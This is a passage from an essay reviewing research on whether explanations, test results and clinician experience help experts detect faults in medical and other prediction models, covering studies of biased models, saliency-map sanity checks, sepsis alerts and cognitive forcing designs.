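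The strongest objection is that choosing a readable model may harm patients' health. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports Watson and colleagues' argument that doctors must use whatever technology leads to the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. Whether this conflicts with Rudin's proposal depends on how much accuracy a readable model loses, which varies with the data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds additive models competitive on small tables but weaker when many inputs interact.

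Koike (2026), in *BAM*, found that adding pairs of inputs to an additive model raised its AUC for predicting diabetes only from 0.829 to 0.831, but cut its typical error in predicting bicycle rentals from about 100 bicycles to 49. The time of day presumably affects rentals differently on working days than at weekends, which separate curves can't capture. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that, for predicting quantities, a dataset's characteristics indicate which methods will do best, so developers can partly anticipate such problems.

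Opaque models have also improved since Rudin wrote. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a public ranking of methods for tables of data. By September 2026, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the top ten were all either foundation models (large networks trained in advance for use on many different tables) or automated systems that tune and combine models. None of these gives a doctor a set of curves to read. But the ranking uses Elo ratings, which count a narrow win as much as a big one, so it doesn't show whether a hospital would notice the difference. A hospital could find out by fitting both an opaque model and a readable one to its own patients' data, which is roughly the proof that Rudin asks for.

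A model can also be too large or complicated to read in practice, even if every part of it is visible. Caruana and colleagues' second example, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,000 terms. They suggest showing doctors only the terms that matter most for each patient, but doctors could then miss a fault in the others. Koike adds that many additive models have such jagged curves and grids that experts can't compare them with what they know, and proposes restricting the models to simpler shapes.

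Even short rules can mislead. *No silver bullet* points out that a reason read directly from a model may include conditions that make no difference. A decision tree might first split patients at age 65, then sound an alarm for high lactate in both age groups. A doctor following one path would read "over 65 with high lactate" and wrongly conclude that age mattered.

### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

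Most hospital doctors will see a model's advice about one patient at a time, perhaps with a heatmap, and will never examine the model's curves at length. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, tested whether the advice and heatmap are enough for doctors to spot a faulty model.

Researchers recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states for an online survey. Each clinician read the symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. The clinicians judged two patients without help, six with a model's predictions, and one after consulting an imaginary colleague. Miliard reports in *JAMA research* that for three of the six,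 the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

One biased model rated anyone aged 80 or over as likely to have pneumonia. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team meant the fault to be obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model.

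Clinicians working alone were right 73% of the time. The table shows how the predictions changed that figure for the 226 clinicians who saw heatmaps and the 231 who did not.

| Predictions | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased models did much more harm than the standard ones did good, and heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm. Without heatmaps, the harm came mainly from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients didn't have.

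Heatmaps may not have helped much with the good predictions either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions and to 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps, but the second increase could be due to chance.

The clinicians in Jabbour's study knew that pneumonia affects the lungs. Perhaps they didn't realise that heatmap colour over the collarbones meant the model was using the collarbones, or they thought the heatmap was wrong rather than the prediction. The biased prediction also sounded reasonable, because older people get pneumonia more often. Jabbour said that clinicians need to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

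The study took place online, where mistakes had no consequences, and radiologists might have done better. But its clinicians were typical of the people who would use such a model. The study didn't test a written warning that the model gives high scores to everyone over 80, which clinicians could have read without any skill in interpreting heatmaps.

### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

The biased models' heatmaps at least pointed to the fault, but other heatmaps would look much the same whatever the model had learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

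For the first check, a researcher makes a heatmap from a trained network, then replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and makes another. Random weights contain no information about X-rays, so the heatmap should change completely. The second check compares the trained network with one trained on shuffled labels, where an X-ray of a healthy lung might be labeled "pneumonia".

A method called guided backpropagation did badly. Its heatmaps hardly changed, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using any model. A doctor could easily be impressed by a crisp outline of the lungs that gives no information about the diagnosis. Grad-CAM, which several of the clinical studies used, passed the test.

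Researchers still use the first check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it in stages, scrambling the layers nearest the output first and measuring how closely each new heatmap matches the original. Passing the check proves only that a heatmap depends on the model. In Rudin's example of what can still go wrong, the heatmap for why a picture shows a husky can look almost identical to the one for why it shows a flute.

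Researchers can test faithfulness on tabular data by changing the inputs. *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability* (Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) does this with models that use experts' scores for signs in seismic data to predict whether drilling will find oil or gas. An input's necessity is how often changing it alone reverses the prediction. Its sufficiency is how often copying its value to a site with the opposite prediction reverses that site's prediction.

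Inputs that SHAP or LIME ranked highly did not always rank highly on these two measures. The rankings aren't necessarily wrong, but a geologist who sees an input at the top of a SHAP chart might assume that changing it would change the prediction. She can use this test to check whether it would.

Even a faithful explanation may not help someone who doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image models to use shortcuts added to the pictures. They then tested feature-attribution heatmaps, a method that looks for human concepts inside the network, and a method that lists the most influential training examples. None worked well when the user didn't already know about the shortcut, especially if it was hard to see. If the shortcut is a blurred background, for example,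 a heatmap can highlight the background but can't show that the blur is what matters.

Feature attributions also sometimes suggested a shortcut in models that weren't using one. An expert who relied on them might therefore reject a sound model as well as accept a faulty one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) partly disputes this, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. But both studies compare explanations from models with and without the shortcut, and a doctor normally has only one model to examine.

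### Audits that took longer

Hospitals have discovered, without any explanation method, that models were relying on shortcuts. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a pneumonia-detection model that performed very well until researchers tried it on X-rays from elsewhere. Looking inside the model then helped to explain the failure. It had learned to recognise the X-ray machine in an intensive care unit, where most patients were seriously ill.

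Alex DeGrave and colleagues used explanations more systematically in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), examining models that seemed to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays but did much worse on X-rays from new hospitals. Heatmaps and computer-altered X-rays showed that the models were using features such as text markers at the edge of the image and the position of the patient's shoulders.

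Their later study, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023), examined five models that distinguish melanomas from similar-looking moles. For each picture, a generative model made realistic versions altered to push the classifier towards the opposite answer. Dermatologists then described what had changed. If the mole became darker and more uneven as the predicted risk rose, the classifier was probably using the mole's pigment, while pinker skin around the mole suggested that it was using a feature outside the mole.

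The dermatologists found that the classifiers used some of the signs they use themselves, including patterns of pigment. But the classifiers also responded to the colour balance of the photograph and the texture of the surrounding skin. Colour balance depends on the camera and the lighting, so it is a bad reason to diagnose cancer. Skin texture is harder to judge, because it can be a sign of sun damage, which raises the risk of melanoma.

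These altered pictures show what the classifier responded to in a form that dermatologists already know how to describe, unlike the heatmaps in Jabbour's study. The dermatologists also saw many examples, and their task was to look for faults, so they didn't have to notice one while diagnosing a patient.

Weather scientists have begun to make similar checks. Higgs (2026) asks how anyone can know that an AI weather model's internal logic is physically sensible. One way to check is to calculate how much a forecast would change if each starting value were slightly different. Meteorologists have long done this with physical simulations, so they can compare those results with the AI model's. Higgs cites a 2025 study by Baño and colleagues that calculated these sensitivities for both kinds of model. If a model's forecast of tomorrow's wind in one place depended on today's temperature on the other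 side of the world, a meteorologist would have good reason to be suspicious. But the calculation requires a specialist and a good deal of computing, and it wouldn't fit into a forecaster's shift.

### Teaching experts a network's concepts

Experts may also learn from a network's internals when the network is better at a task than they are. Lisa Schut and colleagues tested this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human.

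The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal numbers that separated its chosen line of play from weaker alternatives. They kept a pattern only if it was uncommon in human games and if positions illustrating it could teach an earlier version of the program to play better. Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions illustrating these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions illustrating the same patterns. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

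The study had only four participants and no comparison group that practised on other positions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the task. The grandmasters also learned by studying moves, without reading the network's internal numbers. They could assume that the program was right and check its idea by playing out the moves. A doctor who sees an unfamiliar pattern in a pneumonia model can't do either, and the pattern might be a discovery or another misleading rule like the one about asthma.

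Biologists can partly check a model's internals against their databases. In *InterPLM* (2025), Elana Simon and James Zou used a sparse autoencoder to study a network trained on protein sequences. The autoencoder rewrites the network's internal numbers as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at once, which makes each entry easier to interpret. Thousands of entries corresponded to features biologists recognise, such as the places where proteins bind to other molecules, and some pointed to labels missing from the databases. This is good evidence that the network contains meaningful biology. But the researchers mostly used automated methods to match entries to existing records, and they did not test whether seeing the entries would help a biologist spot a wrong prediction.

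### Why some experts found the fault

The experts who found faults and the experts who missed them worked under very different conditions. The table includes the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study, who looked for planted errors in a model of people's incomes.

| Who looked | Time | What they saw | Knew the subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors and researchers on the pneumonia project | Project meetings | The rule itself | Yes | Found the asthma fault |
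| Dermatologists in DeGrave and colleagues' audit | A long examination | Many altered pictures | Yes | Found several shortcuts |
| Data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study | One session | SHAP charts or additive curves | Not especially | Found 2.5 of 6 faults on average |
| Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study | One survey | One heatmap per patient | Yes | Mostly kept relying on the biased model |

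Neither a faithful explanation nor knowledge of the subject is enough by itself. Some of Kaur's data scientists had accurate curves and still accepted a sudden jump in income at age 38, and Jabbour's clinicians knew medicine but did not reject a pneumonia score based on bones. The successful groups had both the explanation and the knowledge, along with time and a reason to look for errors. But these studies differ in too many ways to show how much each condition contributes. A better experiment would give physicians the same additive model with a planted asthma rule, and vary only how much time they had and whether they were treating a patient at the time.

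The fault must also conflict with something the expert knows. Doctors questioned the asthma rule because it contradicted their experience. They would have had no reason to question a rule that exaggerated the risk from a disease they already considered dangerous. Only data on what happened to patients with that disease could have exposed the error.

Finding a fault is more useful to someone who can change the model, though being able to change it doesn't make the fault easier to see. The pneumonia team could correct a weight once and protect every future patient with asthma. A ward doctor who notices the same fault can only ignore the prediction for her current patient, and the next doctor will have to notice it again unless warned.

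## Test results and experience in place of technical understanding

The doctors who questioned the asthma rule had a model they could read and time to discuss it. Most expert users have neither, but they can often look up a model's test results, and after a few months they have their own experience with it. Some philosophers and doctors argue that such evidence is a better reason to trust a model than an explanation of how it works.

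### The argument from reliability

Those who would rely on test results and experience instead of technical understanding point out that professionals already use drugs and instruments they can't explain. They also argue that testing can show whether a model is reliable, and that the explanations now available often describe models badly.

The philosopher Alex London made the best-known case for this view in 2019. Blackman and Veerapen, who reviewed 34 papers on the question, call him a figurehead for one side. London argues that evidence that a treatment works is often sounder than the theory of why it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Relying on theory has also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because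 they expected that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong.

A plausible explanation of how a model works could mislead people in the same way. London therefore wants regulators to limit each model to tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses.

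Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, set out what would make trust in such a model reasonable. They call their view computational reliabilism. It holds that a doctor is justified in believing a model's result if the model produces trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow its calculations. Their example is a program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. They borrow four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

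- the developers have checked the program against known solutions and real measurements
- its results don't depend on arbitrary choices in how the developers built it
- the methods behind it have a record of success or failure elsewhere
- experts in the field have examined and approved it

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that, for decisions about individual patients, current explanation methods are unlikely to achieve any of the benefits their supporters hope for. These benefits are winning health workers' trust, making a model's decisions transparent and reducing bias.

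Durán and Jongsma give a more general reason for doubt. Suppose a hospital doesn't trust a neural network, so it buys a second program that draws heatmaps of what the network is doing. Someone then has to show that the second program describes the network correctly, and that program may be just as hard to understand. Adding a third program to check the second would raise the same doubt.

This objection is fair when someone accepts a heatmap on sight. But researchers can test a heatmap method without following every step of it, for example by scrambling a network's weights and checking whether the heatmap changes. If good test results are enough to justify trusting a model, they should also be enough to justify trusting a program that explains one. The objection also has little force against an additive model, which needs no second program to explain it.

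Durán and Jongsma suggest that insight into a model's workings could count as a further sign of its reliability. At one point they call such insight necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require it.

### Whether a model is like a drug

Critics of the comparison with drugs point out that a drug that worked in a trial will usually work in other hospitals, while a model may not. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. It did better than specialists during development, but in a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the photographs unusable.

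A nurse who knew only the model's accuracy would have had no warning of this. If she had also known that the model needed a clear, well-lit photograph, she could have moved the camera to a brighter room without knowing anything about convolutional networks.

An average score can also hide a group of patients for whom the model is useless. Suppose a model is right about 950 of 1,000 test patients, but about only 20 of the 40 who have a rare blood disorder. A doctor who knows only the 95% figure will put great confidence in the model's predictions for patients with the disorder, even though half of those predictions are wrong. If the developers had left those 40 people out of the test, the score would have risen to 97%.

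London's answer is to test models on several datasets that reflect the variety of real hospitals, and then to run trials that measure patients' health. Such trials would also address the objection that accurate predictions don't guarantee better care because doctors respond to them unpredictably. But no trial includes every kind of patient, so someone still has to notice when a patient is unlike the people the model was tested on.

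Doctors face this problem with drugs too. Blackman and Veerapen quote another critic, who says that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows which facts about the patient she is weighing, and can hold back if the patient's age or ethnic group was rare in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can do the same with an opaque model by comparing her patient with the people in its training data. They argue that this requires developers to be open about how they built and tested the model, but doesn't require anyone to explain its outputs.

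The reply is partly convincing, but it implies that test results alone are not enough. The doctor also needs a description of the training data, which the developers have to publish. She needs to know what the model takes as input too, since comparing ages and ethnic groups would not have revealed the problem with the lighting in Thailand.

Similarly, London argues that the mistake in the asthma case would have been to use the model for a decision nobody had tested it on. This seems right, although the researchers noticed the danger only because they could read the rule.

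### Giving reasons to patients and courts

A doctor who is satisfied with a model's record may still have to explain her decision to someone else. *Artificial intelligence in primary care*, a 2026 review, reports that clinicians worry about whether they can explain a recommendation to a patient and about who is responsible if it is wrong.

Some ethicists argue that patients can't properly consent to treatment if nobody can tell them how a model reached its diagnosis. Blackman and Veerapen disagree, because consent has normally required an account of a treatment's risks and benefits, not of its mechanism. They cite estimates that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms, and doctors still treat these patients.

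The doctor will usually also have reasons of her own. If the sepsis alarm sounds and she finds that the patient has a fever and falling blood pressure, she can tell his family about those. When the alarm is her only reason, she can tell them how often such alarms are right, but that may not satisfy a family who want to know what is wrong with him.

Some critics argue that if a patient comes to harm, a doctor who followed an unexplained recommendation can't defend it in court, and one who rejected it can't show what was wrong with it. Defenders of opaque models reply that a court would ask whether the doctor acted with reasonable care, and a careful decision can still turn out badly. They add that expert witnesses would probably want the training data, test results and regulatory documents more than a heatmap. Both sides are predicting what courts will do, and neither offers much case law.

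Durán and Jongsma note that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners, although few could fully explain how the machines work. Blackman and Veerapen share their conclusion but reject the comparison, because the radiologists who interpret the scans do understand the physics. They prefer to compare opaque models with clinical guidelines, where about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence. However, a doctor can read a guideline to see which patients it is meant for, which she can't learn from a risk score alone.

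Even when a prediction is reliable, doctors can disagree about what to do. Durán and Jongsma imagine a model that warns of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately to be safe. Another waits for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects. Both may believe the model. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this difference between believing a result and being justified in acting on it. They find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

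Durán and Jongsma, who defend opaque models, answered several such critics in *Response to our reviewers* (2021). They say that a doctor should at least understand a model's input data and the quality of that data, and be able to judge whether the model's output is reasonable. They are willing to leave out the technique, and agree that it would be too much to expect her to be a programmer as well. The two sides are therefore closer than the titles of their papers suggest.

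Blackman and Veerapen conclude that explanations aren't necessary as long as a clinician makes the final decision. But they accept the arguments from fairness and fundamental rights against opaque models that decide on their own.

### Feedback compared with explanations

If experience can replace explanation, people who see how a model's predictions turn out should use the model better than people who see explanations of those predictions. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) reports this comparison with 1,511 laypeople in two online experiments.

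The participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then saw the prediction of a model that was right about 79% of the time, and could revise their estimate. Some also saw a chart of the inputs that mattered most to the model in general, and others saw a chart for the particular couple. In half of the conditions, participants got feedback after each couple on whether there had been a second date. Everyone judged two couples for practice and then ten more.

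The table shows the effect, in standard deviations, of each kind of information compared with seeing the prediction alone. The figures are the midpoints of the published confidence intervals.

| Added information | Weight of advice, experiment 1 | Weight of advice, experiment 2 | Error, experiment 1 | Error, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on outcomes | +0.30 | +0.27 | −0.16 | −0.05 |
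| Chart of the model in general | +0.15 | +0.09 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Chart for this couple | +0.13 | +0.14 | −0.05 | +0.01 |

Feedback made people follow the model more in both experiments. The charts had smaller effects, most of which could have been due to chance. Feedback clearly reduced errors only in the first experiment, and the charts did not clearly reduce them in either.

Feedback also made people's reactions more extreme. The share of answers that went past the model's prediction rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. Ahn and colleagues say accuracy improved only slightly because of these reactions.

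They are probably right about the people who moved away from the model. Going past the prediction was less harmful, since average error kept falling until people had moved about twice as far as the model suggested. The way the study measured error helps explain this. Suppose the true chance of a second date is 70%. Someone who answers 70% will be 30 points off in seven cases out of ten and 70 points off in the other three, an average of 42. Someone who answers 100% will be off by only 30 points on average.

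The experiment gave people good conditions for learning from experience, because they found out the answer within moments and the model was wrong often enough for them to notice. Even so, one bad result had a strong effect. When people followed the model and did worse than their own first estimate, they relied on it less for the next couple, and their errors grew. The study didn't report separately how often people followed right and wrong predictions, so it can't show whether feedback helped them tell the two apart or just taught them that the model was fairly good.

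### Six months with a sepsis alert

Doctors who use a model at work learn about it gradually, and from more than its results. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at an American hospital in 2018 and 2019. All had used TREWS, a machine-learning alert for sepsis, for at least six months.

None of the 20 clinicians fully understood the machine learning behind the system. It had learned combinations of warning signs from five years of records, but some thought it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert had done. Some were curious to know more, but they didn't think understanding the logic of a particular alert would change what they did. The screen put a star beside the measurements that mattered most, but clinicians had little time to explore features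 like this.

They had come to trust the alert partly by watching how it behaved with different kinds of patients. Many started using it because a colleague or head of department recommended it or because they had read how the developers tested it. They could also question the developers at training sessions and have the alert's sensitivity adjusted. One emergency physician wanted to know about the patients in the development and validation data and "whether that group looks like the patients that I'm treating". Forecasters had also asked for test results and a chance to try a product themselves.

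The alert's design made it easier to learn from. At the clinicians' request, it went off only after there was a sign that an organ was failing, so a doctor could usually go to the bedside and check. An earlier warning might save more lives, but the doctor would have nothing to check it against. The researchers asked clinicians what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared. Some wanted evidence from a clinical trial, and others said they would need to see patients develop sepsis after somebody had dismissed the alert.

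In two years of data from five hospitals, TREWS identified 82% of sepsis cases, and 38% of the alerts that clinicians evaluated were for actual sepsis. A doctor who used it regularly would see many false alarms and soon learn not to treat every alert as a diagnosis. Missed cases would be harder to learn from, because they produce no alert.

Henry and colleagues describe how these clinicians came to trust the alert, but not whether they trusted it on the right occasions. The interviews were at one hospital where the alert was popular, and some of the researchers had helped to develop it. Several clinicians worried that colleagues would stop examining patients properly and follow its alerts without question.

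### When trust comes from agreement

People who can't see how cases turn out may judge a model by how often it agrees with them. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, observed this in five psychologists who screen applicants for treatment at an online clinic in Denmark. In sessions of about an hour, the psychologists used four invented patients to try out a neural network that predicts from questionnaire answers which of four treatments a patient needs. None of the psychologists had used AI in their routine work.

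The participants' trust in the model grew as they went through the cases. One said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me," but then wondered whether both of them might be wrong. Another saw no reason to distrust the model because everything fitted their own clinical judgement. Once participants trusted the model, a disagreement made them pause but didn't change their general opinion of it. Kelly and colleagues warn that early agreement may encourage confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only what supports a belief.

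Agreement is especially weak evidence here because the developers trained the model to predict the treatments that the clinic's own psychologists had chosen for 1,068 earlier patients. Its agreement with the clinic's staff shows that it has learned their habits, but not that patients get better on the treatments it suggests.

The session taught the psychologists some things that test results could not have. In one case, all the questionnaire scores were low, and several psychologists were unsure what was wrong. The model's explanation pointed to an answer in which the patient reported a phobia, which some of the psychologists had overlooked. They could check this in the record immediately.

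All five were also concerned that the model didn't use what patients wrote in their own words. They knew that a patient's scores could look like a clear case of depression while the text described something quite different. They needed only a list of inputs and knowledge of the job to make this criticism. It also affected how they were willing to use the model. They would let it send clear cases on to an interview, but not turn anyone away, and they wanted evidence of its accuracy first.

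### What experience cannot teach

Some errors are too rare for one person to learn about by using a model. Suppose a model makes a serious error in 2% of cases, at random. A doctor who has used it for 50 patients has this chance of never having met one:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

In a department of 20 such doctors, about seven would have seen no errors. Each would need to see 149 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Fifty patients without an error don't rule out a much worse model, since one that fails in 5.8% of cases would still have a 5% chance of making no errors in 50 patients.

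The calculation also assumes that doctors recognise every error. If half of the errors go unnoticed, the chance of seeing none in 50 patients rises to about 61%.

But about 18% of doctors will see a serious error within their first ten patients, and if they react like the participants in the speed-dating experiment, they may stop following a model that is right 98% of the time. Two colleagues could easily form opposite opinions of the same model even if neither misjudged what they saw.

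The 20 doctors would learn more by pooling their cases. Together they have treated 1,000 patients and should expect about 20 serious errors. A shared record of these errors would give a better estimate of the error rate than any one doctor's memory. It might also reveal a pattern, such as most of the errors involving patients on immune-suppressing drugs. A doctor who rarely treats such patients could use the model for years without noticing that pattern alone.

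Pooling doesn't help with outcomes that nobody observes. If the sepsis alarm sounds, the doctor gives antibiotics and the patient recovers, she may never know whether he would have developed sepsis without them. If the alarm doesn't sound and a patient goes home, he may fall ill and go to another hospital. The Danish psychologists don't treat the applicants they turn away, so they seldom learn which ones they should have accepted. Experience would not have exposed the asthma rule either while asthma patients kept going to intensive care.

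Forecasters are better off because they usually know by the next day whether hail fell. But in thinly populated areas there may be nobody to report it, so a correct warning can look like a false alarm. A forecaster who judged the hail model by these reports would learn to distrust it in the places where she has the least information about what happened.

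## Matching the detail to the moment and the reader

Forecasters can't learn from experience how a model performs in places where nobody reports hail, so somebody has to tell them. Timing also matters because a fact that helps in a March training session can distract them during a June storm. Designers have several ways to control how much a reader sees at once, and researchers have tested most of them, though more often on laypeople than on professionals.

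### A summary that opens into detail

Progressive disclosure means showing a short summary first and letting the reader open the rest. The hail model's page might begin with one line explaining that the model was trained on storms between April and July. One click would open the list of 29 inputs, and another would open the test results.

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) recommends this layered design for people who are tired or short of time. The researchers observed that users often stopped reading long texts after the first sentence, and one expert complained of "30 plots slapped down". These observations are good evidence that people leave long explanations unread, but they don't show that people would open the right layer of a shorter one.

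*Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) had 32 people assess AI systems after reading descriptions of their training data. The descriptions were either summaries or detailed accounts, and readers either saw all the information at once or opened it piece by piece. The detailed accounts increased cognitive load, but they also made people feel they understood the system better, and people preferred them. Opening the information piece by piece did not reliably reduce the load, although people felt they learned more that way.

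This result is not very surprising, because someone who opens every layer reads just as much as before and also has to click. There was also little overload to reduce, since load averaged only 3.5 on a seven-point scale even with the detailed account. The participants had no consequential decision to make. Layering should help most when a hurried reader leaves the lower layers closed, and the experiment didn't create that situation.

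Anik and Bunt are wary of the favourable ratings. In *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), they report that participants read some parts of the detailed account and overlooked others, perhaps favouring whatever supported their first impression. The researchers tried to measure understanding by scoring people's criticisms of each system, but readers drew different, defensible conclusions from the same facts. The summaries sometimes left people doubtful, which may be appropriate when they have read only a few lines about a system.

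What goes in the top layer probably matters more than the number of layers. If the summary gives the model's accuracy but not its worst failure, readers who don't click through to the details will be misled.

### Explanations on request

Designers can also show an explanation only when someone asks for it. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) showed a prototype to 16 people who provide HIV care in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. The prototype displayed a patient's risk of viral failure, when treatment no longer controls the virus, and a separate view listed the inputs that had influenced the model most.

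The participants mostly wanted an explanation when the prediction differed from their own judgement. One said they might click to see why the model rated a patient as high risk if they would have said moderate or low, but probably wouldn't if they agreed with it. These were interviews about a mock-up with three illustrative patients, so the study did not measure what clinicians click on during a working day.

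Asking only after a disagreement saves time, but it misses every mistake the clinician and the model share. Suppose each answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 80 of 100 patients. The table shows two ways their mistakes could overlap.

| | Mistakes unrelated | Mistakes often shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Only the clinician wrong | 16 | 8 |
| Only the model wrong | 16 | 8 |
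| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |

If her mistakes and the model's are unrelated, she disagrees with the model about 32 patients, which gives her a reason to reconsider 16 of her 20 mistakes. If she and the model often make the same mistakes, she has a reason to reconsider only 8.

In HIV care, clinicians and the model seem likely to make the same mistakes, because the clinicians looked first at viral load and the count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model used both. Clinicians would more easily notice a mistake that arose because the model lacked information only they had, such as that a patient had lost his home. A prediction can also be right for a bad reason. A clinician who already suspected pneumonia in an 85-year-old would have agreed with Jabbour and colleagues' biased model and would not have asked for the heatmap, which highlighted the patient's bones.

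In an earlier experiment, in 2024, Anik and Bunt gave 39 people the same facts about the training data of an automated hiring system, either as a continuous story or as answers to questions they could select. People who chose their own questions made more precise criticisms and felt more in control. But they investigated only what they already suspected, according to *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?*, Anik's summary of the study. People who read the story more often connected several problems.

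So if a fact matters even when the expert agrees with the model, as a missing input does, the system should show it without being asked. A hospital could also have someone read the explanation for one in twenty cases, chosen at random from those where the doctor and model agreed. This would find some shared mistakes without adding anything to the screens for the other cases.

An expert who asks for an explanation needs one she can check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. A button that opens a 30-bar chart could easily fail that condition.

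### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick decision so that the person has to think about it. Medicine and aviation use checklists and deliberate pauses for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in a study of 199 laypeople recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

The participants looked at pictures of meals. For each one, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something lower in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained each with an estimate of the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. There were six groups:

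- one had no AI
- one saw the suggestions and explanations immediately
- one also saw how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure
- one had to click a button to see the suggestions
- one waited 30 seconds for them
- one chose a replacement alone, then saw the suggestions and could change the answer

The last three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing explanations immediately, although people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. The designs that reduced over-reliance most got the worst ratings for ease of use, appeal and trust, so a developer who chose among the six by customer satisfaction would probably reject those designs.

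The designs also take time. A 30-second wait on each of 40 alerts would take up 20 minutes of a doctor's shift. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase cognitive load and worsen performance. It seems better to save forcing for a few decisions where a mistake would be serious and a minute's delay would do little harm.

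Newer tests have given mixed results. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Some saw only part of an explanation and were meant to work out the rest. They accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but people who saw a full explanation accepted fewer still. In tasks like these, a full explanation makes the answer easy to check, and hiding part of it makes checking harder.

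The usual method with professionals is to ask for their own answer first. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists' opinions of such measures, cites an experiment in which radiologists either saw an AI's assessment along with the X-ray or recorded a provisional diagnosis first. Those who answered first found the AI less helpful and agreed with it less, which is an improvement only if the AI is wrong.

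The dermatologists in Küper, Lodde and colleagues' *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) agreed with the AI's advice too little. Each of the 223 participants classified 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant, saw the advice, and then gave a final answer.

| First answer and advice | Cases | What the dermatologists did |
|---|---|---|
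| Dermatologist wrong, AI right | 1,384 | Switched to the right answer in 139 (10%) |
| Dermatologist right, AI wrong | 569 | Kept the right answer in 487 (86%) |

The dermatologists corrected 139 mistakes but gave up 82 right answers, a net gain of 57 correct answers in about 5,350 judgements. This matches the 1-percentage-point improvement Küper and colleagues report. If the dermatologists had adopted the AI's answer every time, their accuracy would have risen by about 15 points.

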